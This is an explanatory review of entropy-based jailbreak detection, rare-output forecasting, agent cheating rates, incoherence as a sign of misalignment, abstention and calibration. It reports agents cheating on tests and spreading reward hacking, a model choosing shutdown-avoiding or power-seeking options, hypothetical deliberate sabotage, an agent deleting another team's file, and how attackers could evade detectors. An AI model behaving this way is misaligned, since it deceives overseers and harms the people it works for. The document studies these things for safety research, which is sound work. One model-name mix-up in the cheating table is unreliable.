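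*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that rejects a prompt if the full entropy of the first token exceeds a threshold. On Llama 3 8B, it rejected between 37% and 77% of ordinary questions altered with typos and synonyms, depending on the dataset. The results table lists the false-alarm rates on unaltered questions as "TBC".

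Abouzaid and colleagues report results on harmful prompts only for a hybrid that combines the entropy detector with two other defences. The hybrid rejected 97% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench dataset and 86% of a collection of jailbreaks from the internet. It is unclear how much entropy contributed, and they give no false-alarm rate for either result.

In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) use the probability of the most likely first token to detect jailbreaks, expecting it to be lower for jailbreaks than for harmless prompts. Against one kind of attack, this had an AUROC of 0.89 on Llama 2 7B, but 0.17 on Vicuna 7B and 0.05 on Vicuna 13B. The Vicuna scores were below 0.5 because the probability was generally higher for the jailbreaks.

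Chen and colleagues largely corrected this by adding a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant", before the prompt and raising the temperature used for scoring. The AUROCs for the two Vicuna models rose to 0.80 and 0.94. Raising the temperature can help because it can change which of two prompts looks more certain. In their example, three tokens have logits of 10, 9 and 1 after the first prompt and 10, 8 and 8 after the second. At a temperature of 1, the second prompt has the higher top probability (0.79 versus 0.73), but at a temperature of 2, the first does (0.62 versus 0.58).

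### Entropy across the prompt

A detector that works on the prompt could stop a request before the model writes anything. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) measured how uncertain a model is about each next token as it reads a prompt. It did this at eight of the model's layers, the successive stages of computation that turn text into a prediction. It used the logit lens, which converts a layer's hidden state into token probabilities as if it had come from the last layer.

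They compared average entropy with its trend over the prompt. One measure of trend is Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs in which the later token has higher entropy minus the share in which it has lower entropy. If the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5 and 3, one pair rises and five fall, so τ is −0.67. Shuffling the tokens' entropies would leave the average unchanged but could change τ. A second measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts.

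The table gives the AUROC for separating harmful prompts from ordinary ones, averaged over six pairs of datasets. The middle layer is about 69% of the way through the model.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monotonicity, middle layer | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Kendall's τ, middle layer | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Average entropy, middle layer | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
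| Average entropy, last layer | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that average entropy carries little signal. That is fair for the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, but their appendix results contradict it for the last layers of Llama and Qwen3, where the average did nearly as well as the best trend.

The study is about harmful wording more than jailbreaks. Most of its harmful prompts are undisguised requests, and the researchers didn't check whether the models would comply. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B were base models, so a conflict with safety training can't explain their results. Prompt length or topic might explain them, but the researchers leave a comparison with such simple features to future work.

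### Does entropy rise or fall?

These studies measure different quantities on different text, and they disagree about the direction.

| Study | Quantity | Text measured | Change with harmful prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shen and colleagues | Average token entropy | Whole response | Higher than for safe responses in all four models |
| Rubenbauer and colleagues | Weighted surprise | First ten response tokens | Higher than for harmless prompts in six of eight models |
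| Chen and colleagues | Top token's probability | First response token | Lower in Llama 2, higher in Vicuna, for one attack |
| Nikolenko and colleagues | Trend in entropy | Prompt | Falls in Llama and Qwen3, rises in Gemma |

Safety training may explain much of the disagreement about responses. Rubenbauer and colleagues argue that entropy rises when a jailbreak pushes a model away from its trained refusals. Vicuna had little safety training and answered 86% of their openly harmful requests, so a jailbreak had few refusals to overcome. If they are right, entropy works worst on models with little safety training, which most need monitoring.

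Semantic entropy has a related problem. It might detect a jailbreak that makes a model refuse in some samples and comply in others. For example, two refusals, two harmful answers and one evasive answer would give an entropy of 1.05 nats. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a test of this idea that AI agents ran on Llama and Qwen models and wrote up with little human help. Semantic entropy missed between 85% and 98% of harmful prompts. Most of these misses were harmless because the model refused in nearly the same words every time, but a model that complied every time would also have an entropy of zero.

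### False alarms and thresholds

SENTRY's threshold is the score that 75% of harmless prompts fall below, so it flags a quarter of harmless prompts by design. If one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak and SENTRY catches all of them, about 0.4% of the prompts it flags will be jailbreaks. Its precision was much higher in the tests because a third of the test prompts were jailbreaks.

The false-alarm rate can be even higher on new prompts. For Llama 3 8B, the threshold was 0.21, based on 50 harmless prompts. Rubenbauer and colleagues also scored a larger set of prompts that the model had answered, drawn from a dataset of harmless conversations. Their average score was 0.24, so the threshold would probably have flagged more than half of them.

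Abouzaid and colleagues set a separate threshold for each dataset, ranging from 0.67 for the internet jailbreaks to 4.60 for a set of prompt injections (instructions meant to override a system's own). A first-token entropy of 2 would trigger a warning with the first threshold but not the second. Requests to a deployed system don't come labeled by dataset, so the system has no basis for choosing a threshold. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) cites a related finding about safety detectors in general, whose AUROCs were 8 to 16.5 points higher when the training and test data came from the same source.

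Harmless prompts on sensitive subjects are even harder to classify. Nikolenko and colleagues repeated their test with harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, such as a request to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The AUROC of monotonicity fell to 0.35 for Llama and Qwen3 and 0.44 for Gemma, which means the detector tended to rate these prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones. The researchers call this a diagnostic and not a failure, because most real requests are routine. But a filter that can only separate harmful requests from routine ones may mostly be recognising sensitive topics. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that other kinds of detector also misclassify harmless prompts containing safety-related words.

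### Attackers who know about the detector

Rubenbauer et al. assume that attackers won't try to evade SENTRY, and they warn that attackers could look for prompts that keep uncertainty low. Abouzaid et al. and Nikolenko et al. leave such attacks to future work. The detection rates all three groups report therefore apply only to attackers who don't adapt to the detector.

Attackers can quickly adapt to filters based on the perplexity of the prompt. These filters detect unnatural text, so they miss fluent jailbreaks. In Chen and colleagues' tests, perplexity had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.53 on one group of handwritten jailbreaks, about the same as guessing. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) likewise found that defences designed for odd strings of tokens largely fail against attacks that work through meaning.

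Changing an attack to evade a detector can make the attack less effective. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) tested a detector based on signs of refusal inside the model, rather than on entropy, against attacks optimised to avoid it. The detector caught fewer of these attacks, but they also produced harmful answers less often because the optimisation garbled the requests. Attackers may be able to avoid an entropy detector without this trade-off, since Mistral and the DeepSeek model answered plainly worded harmful requests with low scores.

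## What does entropy miss about rare or inconsistent behaviour?

Entropy doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves or how much harm results. A model that almost always misbehaves can have the same entropy as one that almost never does. A harmful output can also be too rare to change the entropy noticeably and still reach many users.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of its runs. The entropy of this yes-or-no outcome is

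H(m) = −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m)

and swapping m with 1 − m leaves it unchanged.

| Misbehaviour rate | Entropy in nats | Chance that ten runs include no misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.056 | 90.4% |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 0.056 | practically zero |

Ten runs are enough to tell a rate of 1% from one of 99%, but only if someone checks what the model did as well as how much the runs varied. Entropy also doesn't measure severity. A 1% chance of a spelling mistake and a 1% chance of deleting a customer's files both have an entropy of 0.056 nats.

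An output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds only about 0.001 nats to the entropy, yet it would appear about 100 times over a million requests. Testers would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Forecasting outputs too rare to sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces a particular behaviour. If the behaviour is writing one specific harmful text, this probability is the product of the text's token probabilities. Researchers can calculate it in a single pass through the model, even when the probability is one in a billion.

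Much of the risk comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, and larger sets of prompts contain more extreme ones. Write p(n) for the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The method assumes that a transformed version of p(n) rises in a straight line with ln n:

−ln(−ln p(n)) = c + d ln n

Jones and colleagues fit the constants c and d to the ten highest scores in a small test set, then extend the line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts such a line for many distributions.

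In an invented example, one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.01%. The transformed scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so the score rises by 0.41 each time the number of prompts, n, grows tenfold. Extending this trend gives a probability of about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

They tested this on prompts seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for much larger sets. The baseline fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts, including the typical ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten.

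| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 means the forecast was off by a factor of about 50. Forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Underestimates give developers false reassurance, and the method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

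The last row of the table combines the risks from all the prompts. If each prompt produces one response, the chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − Π(1 − p_i)

where p_i is the elicitation probability of prompt i. A million prompts with a one-in-a-million chance each give a 63% chance of at least one harmful output, although the yes-or-no entropy for each prompt is only 0.000015 nats.

Calculating the probability of one text misses other texts that are just as harmful. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and looked for telltale keywords. The average error for the worst prompt fell to a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten). But 500 samples can't measure a probability below 1 in 500, which leaves less room for large errors.

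In a further test, researchers checked whether any of 100,000 system prompts, the developer's standing instructions to a model, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability that any prompt would give such an option were off by 5 percentage points on average. They were off by 14 points when no system prompt in the test set had made the misaligned option more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The questions were synthetic and multiple-choice, so the results may not predict what a model does when it acts freely.

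All these forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts, but attackers will change their prompts when the first ones fail. The experiments also extended the line by a factor of only about a thousand, far short of the billions of requests that a deployed model may receive.

### Cheating rates change with the situation

Later tests of AI agents show how much a misbehaviour rate can depend on the circumstances. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines two of its figures with three from the same test reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Each entropy is calculated as if the average were a single probability.

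| Model | Runs with cheating | Entropy in nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.047 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 0.171 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 0.279 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.693 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.660 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok 4.7 but has lower entropy because its cheating rate is further from 50%. Even a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs. The rates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

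Models with the same average cheating rate can behave very differently. A model with a rate of 8% might cheat every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. Whether it cheats would have zero entropy in every scenario, and developers could look for what those two have in common. Another model might cheat in 8% of runs in every scenario, with an entropy of 0.279 nats in each. Five runs of a scenario would miss this model's cheating 66% of the time.

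Agents can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. At these rates, the entropy of the choice between cheating and not cheating falls from 0.63 to 0.23 nats as cheating becomes nearly universal.

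Exposure also affected later work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' submissions to see, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The entropies are 0.61 and 0.63 nats, so entropy barely changes even though the rate more than doubles. Most agents still copied a cheat when it was labelled as rejected. A forecast based on agents working alone would miss these effects.

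*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that evaluates the result. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. The paper suggests that training suppresses cheating only while models can still find an honest solution.

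Measured rates also depend on what the tests detect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in agents' reasoning and actions, and treats its figures as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI warned the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may cheat in ways that do more harm and are harder to detect.

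### Right once or right every time?

Inconsistency is a problem even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs are in a picture. Each model answered every question four times, and it counted as consistent on a group only if all 16 answers were correct. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts but were consistent on only 86% of groups on average.

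The last column of the table shows what the stricter score would be if every attempt at every question carried the same independent risk of error.

| Model | One attempt | Same question four times | All 16 attempts | All 16 with equal, independent risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
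| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |

The actual scores are much higher because errors concentrate on a few questions, while the models get most of the others right every time. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall on the stricter test came from questions that a model got wrong in all six recorded attempts, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

A model that gets a question wrong every time may still give a different wrong answer on each attempt, which makes its semantic entropy high. Kelly and colleagues' scores don't distinguish such questions from those where the model repeats the same wrong answer.

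More reasoning often raised scores. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the stricter test rose from 63.1% at low effort to 80.5% at high effort. The gain was 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3 on vision tasks, and Gemini 4 Neon didn't improve overall. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores probably understate reliability on everyday requests.

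### Do inconsistent errors mean that a model has no hidden goal?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use inconsistency to study misalignment. They run a model repeatedly on the same task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across runs, and variance is the part that changes. This split compares a model's runs with the right answer, whereas Chakrabarti's earlier one compared two models' token probabilities. Incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if the model always errs in the same way and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

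For multiple-choice questions, the researchers use a version based on cross-entropy:

E[H(y,f)] = KL(y||f̄) + E[KL(f̄||f)]

Here y is the distribution that puts all its probability on the right answer, f is the model's distribution over the options in one run, and f̄ is the geometric mean of those distributions across runs, rescaled to sum to one. The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance.

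The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software problems and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The models were more incoherent on questions that took longer reasoning. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers split the runs on each question at their median length. The longer runs were still much more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most cases. So longer reasoning may not itself cause incoherence, and a model may reason for longer because its reasoning has already started to go wrong.

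Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their errors were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an algorithm that minimises a mathematical function. Increasing the models' size reduced bias faster than variance, as if they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

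Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The arithmetic of their measure is one reason for doubt. On software problems, they score each test as 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails, and measure the squared distance from 1. If the code passes one test in a share q of runs, then

bias² = (1 − q)², variance = q(1 − q), error = 1 − q

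so incoherence equals q. Applying the same calculation to good behaviour, a model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has an incoherence of 0.99, and one that misbehaves in 99% has an incoherence of 0.01. The measure separates two cases that entropy treats as identical. But a model that deliberately sabotaged one run in 100 would also score 0.99, even if it planned each act of sabotage carefully. Differences between runs don't show whether the model pursued a goal within a run.

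Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as behaviour becomes more consistent. If squared bias falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and variance falls from 0.20 to 0.10, incoherence rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues could measure bias only on tasks with clear right answers, and they believe the training objectives for these tasks were broadly sound. They expect bias to dominate when training rewards the wrong thing, and say their results make research on reward hacking and misspecified goals relatively more important. For open-ended safety questions, they measured only how much the embeddings of the answers varied. Two answers in which the model resists shutdown for different reasons would add to that variation, even though the model's aim is the same in both.

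### Small uncertainties over a long task

An agent makes a long sequence of choices during a task, so entropy adds up over the steps, as it does over the tokens of a text. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of a mistake that the agent never corrects, and a single mistake ruins the result.

| Steps | Average entropy per step in nats | Total entropy in nats | Chance of a correct result |
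| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.56 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.056 | 5.6 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 56 | 0.004% |

A monitor that averages entropy over the task would give all three the same score. Total entropy grows with length, but it also counts harmless choices, such as which of two files to open first. A 95% chance of completing 100 steps correctly requires an error rate of about 0.05% per step.

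Real tasks may go better than this because agents can notice and repair mistakes. If the agent in the example fixed 90% of its mistakes, its chance of completing 100 steps correctly would rise from 37% to 90%. Mistakes may also cluster, as they did in Kelly and colleagues' test. If half the tasks carried no risk and the other half carried a 2% risk per step, the average risk per step would still be 1%, but 57% of the 100-step tasks would succeed. The average entropy per step would be 0.049 nats, close to the original 0.056.

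One mistake can also make later ones more likely. An agent may be uncertain when it makes a mistake but confident in the steps that build on it, as in the long texts Chakrabarti studied. Kelly and colleagues cite studies in which agents completed fewer tasks reliably as the tasks grew longer, and in which their consistency improved more slowly than their average accuracy.

Combining several attempts can remove much of the variation. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answer probabilities over groups of runs, the variance fell in proportion to the number of runs, while the bias stayed the same. This works for questions but often not for actions, because an agent can't always undo an action and try again. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent asked to free up space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Further runs might have shown that the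 agent usually left such files alone, but they wouldn't have restored the file.

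## When should a system decline to answer because it is uncertain?

A system should decline to answer when its chance of being right falls below a threshold, which depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Researchers call this abstention, and it matters most where nobody can undo an error. Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate but lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers.

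### Setting the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − c(1 − p)

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses c and declining scores 0, the expected score for answering is above zero only if the probability of being correct is greater than c/(1 + c). The threshold is 50% for c = 1, 75% for c = 3 and 90% for c = 9. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero and the system should always guess.

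Abstaining can also have drawbacks, such as leaving a person to find the answer. If each abstention loses *a* points, the threshold drops to (*c* − *a*)/(1 + *c*), which is 65% for *c* = 3 and *a* = 0.4.

### From entropy to the chance of being right

The rule depends on the probability that an answer is correct, which entropy alone doesn't determine. An entropy of about 0.7 nats could come from a model that splits its probability evenly between two answers, or from one that gives one answer 80% and divides the rest evenly among three others. With c = 3, a perfectly calibrated system should abstain in the first case and answer in the second. Most systems aren't perfectly calibrated, so developers have to use questions with known answers to measure how often the model is right at each level of entropy.

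Liu reports results for Qwen3-14B on 500 GSM8K maths problems. The model got 84.4% right when it answered every problem, 88.7% when it answered only the 80% with the lowest token entropy, 93.2% when it answered the lowest 50%, and 92.0% when it answered the lowest 30%. We can calculate the approximate accuracy in each band of entropy from these figures.

| Problems ranked by entropy | Number | Right | Accuracy |
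| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest 30% | 150 | 138 | 92% |
| Next 20% | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Next 30% | 150 | 122 | 81% |
| Highest 20% | 100 | 67 | 67% |

With c = 1, the system should answer everything, since even the most uncertain band is right more than half the time. With c = 3 it should skip only the last band, and with c = 9 it should answer only the first two. (The first band's slightly lower accuracy may be chance.)

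Answering only the more certain half avoids 61 errors but gives up 189 right answers, so it beats answering everything only if the penalty for an error, c, is more than about 3.1 points. With c = 3, answering that half scores 182 points, compared with 188 for answering everything and 220 for answering 80%.

Response length worked better than entropy here. Answering only the half of the questions with the shortest responses gave 96.0% accuracy, and adding entropy to length didn't improve error detection. Liu treats length as a sign of difficulty, not uncertainty, and notes that it doesn't predict correctness on factual questions. But a system that only answers maths problems could use length alone to decide when to decline.

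### What do conformal methods guarantee?

Conformal methods use labelled questions to choose a threshold that limits errors on new questions. In one standard version, the developer counts how many of n labelled questions the system would answer wrongly at each threshold. The developer then picks the most permissive threshold for which

(wrong answers + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The chance that the system answers a new question wrongly is then at most α, on average over possible sets of labelled questions. This holds for any model and any uncertainty measure, but only if the new questions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

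The guarantee limits wrong answers to a share α of all questions, including those the system declines. If α is 5% and the system answers only a fifth of the questions, a quarter of its answers could be wrong.

With a poor uncertainty measure, the system answers fewer questions, though the guarantee still holds. With α = 5% and Liu's 500 maths problems, the system is allowed 24 errors. Ranking by entropy would let it answer a little over half the problems, while choosing problems at random would let it answer about 31%. Liu points out that conformal methods can't restore information that the measure lacks. For instance, if semantic entropy is zero on 40% of questions, any threshold must accept all of those questions or none.

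### Do models decline questions that have no answer?

A model can also abstain in the text it generates. Unanswerable questions test this clearly because no definite answer can be right, so under the threshold rule the model should abstain whenever errors are penalized.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise, some have no known answer and others leave out necessary information. For example, one asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. The researchers also made maths and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. They counted plain refusals, caveats and requests for clarification as abstention.

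The share of unanswerable questions on which models abstained ranged from nearly all on one dataset to almost none on MediQ, a medical dataset. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their original versions, and they often gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. Longer reasoning generally made abstention worse, while a carefully written system prompt improved it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The judge that identified abstentions agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, so small differences mean little.

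*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

Newer models still vary widely in how often they answer when they should decline. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) describes a test in which 57 models received 200 invented species names and could reply "NA" if they didn't know the species. The models treated the species as real in 33.6% of responses. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5 nano, 2.5% for GPT-5 and 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. A model that always replied "NA" would get a perfect score, so these results should be read alongside results on real species.

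### Why does right-or-wrong grading reward guessing?

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This is the threshold rule with c = 0, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is then never the best choice. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. They found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its grading guide "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer that contains fabrications.

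Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and abstains on the rest, while another gets the same 60 right, guesses on the other 40, and gets four of those right. The second model has higher accuracy, 64% to 60%, even though it makes 36 more errors. Similarly, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5 mini, although o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5 mini made far fewer errors.

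*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tests how this grading treats a method for reducing errors. Each of four models answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent and abstained if they weren't. This method is roughly semantic entropy with two samples. The table, calculated from the paper's rounded scores, gives shares of all questions except in the last column.

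| Model | Right before | Wrong before | Right with check | Wrong with check | Remaining answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 37% |

The check prevented two to four errors for every correct answer it withheld. But a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank each of these models lower with the check than without it.

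Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. When there was no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so always abstaining would have scored higher. A model that overestimates its chance of being right will answer too often even when the question states the scoring rule.

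The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3.

The argument shows that benchmarks create an incentive to guess, but not how many hallucinations result. Developers can resist the incentive, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5 mini. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that abstains well when given one may not do so in ordinary use.

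### Does RLVR make models overconfident?

RLVR creates the same incentive to guess during training, because a wrong answer and an abstention both receive no reward. Researchers usually measure the effect with expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A group with 90% confidence and 60% accuracy has a gap of 0.30.

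In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The model's average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its calibration error that comes from overconfident groups rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

One paper offers a proof that RLVR's best solution puts all the probability on a single correct response. This overstates the case, because any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. The paper's other argument is more useful. If correct responses tend to be more confident than wrong ones, making them more likely also raises average confidence, which is the wrong direction for a model that is already overconfident. But the proof treats accuracy as fixed when it calculates how to improve calibration, and rising accuracy can itself narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

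*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares models on factual questions. Accuracy and calibration error in the table cover only the questions that all the compared models attempted, and the number of questions differs between model families.

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
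| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, fine-tuned on reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, fine-tuned on reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

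All the reasoning models attempted far more questions than the ordinary ones. But at both Qwen sizes, supervised fine-tuning on reasoning increased attempts about as much as reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) isn't the only cause. Reasoning training had no consistent effect on calibration, since calibration error rose in the Qwen models but fell from DeepSeek-V3 to R1.

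### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state a confidence q along with its answer. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = z − (q − z)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

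p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The derivative of the average reward with respect to the stated confidence q is 2(p − q), where p is the probability that the answer is right. The reward therefore rises until q reaches p and falls afterwards, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. At q = p the average reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

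Log loss also rewards honest confidence reports, but it can reward deliberate errors. If it replaces the Brier score, a model that reports its true probability p of being right gets an average reward of p − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of being right or wrong. At p = 0.5 this is −0.19, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, scores 0. A deliberately wrong answer gets a higher reward whenever p is below about 65%. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty can't exceed 1.

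The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. They also tested it on six other datasets.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
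| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

When the models were trained on maths instead, the calibration reward gave a calibration error of 0.10 on maths problems, compared with 0.26 for RLVR, at almost the same accuracy. The reward affects calibration more than the prompt does. Asking the HotpotQA model trained with RLVR to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

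The calibration reward may not have been necessary for abstention on HotpotQA alone. The average probability of the answer's tokens ranked the answers well enough, with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 for the confidence stated by the model trained with the reward. Token probability had a calibration error of 0.36, but a mapping fitted on labelled questions could have corrected that. The reward had a clearer advantage on the other datasets, where its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.60 for token probability.

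Two later methods are designed to avoid the loss of accuracy that the calibration reward sometimes causes. Ma and colleagues reward the reasoning tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration. They also compare the stated confidence with the share of correct answers in a group of responses, which is less noisy than a single result. On five maths benchmarks, training reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128. Its accuracy was the same as with GRPO and 4.3% higher than with Damani and colleagues' method.

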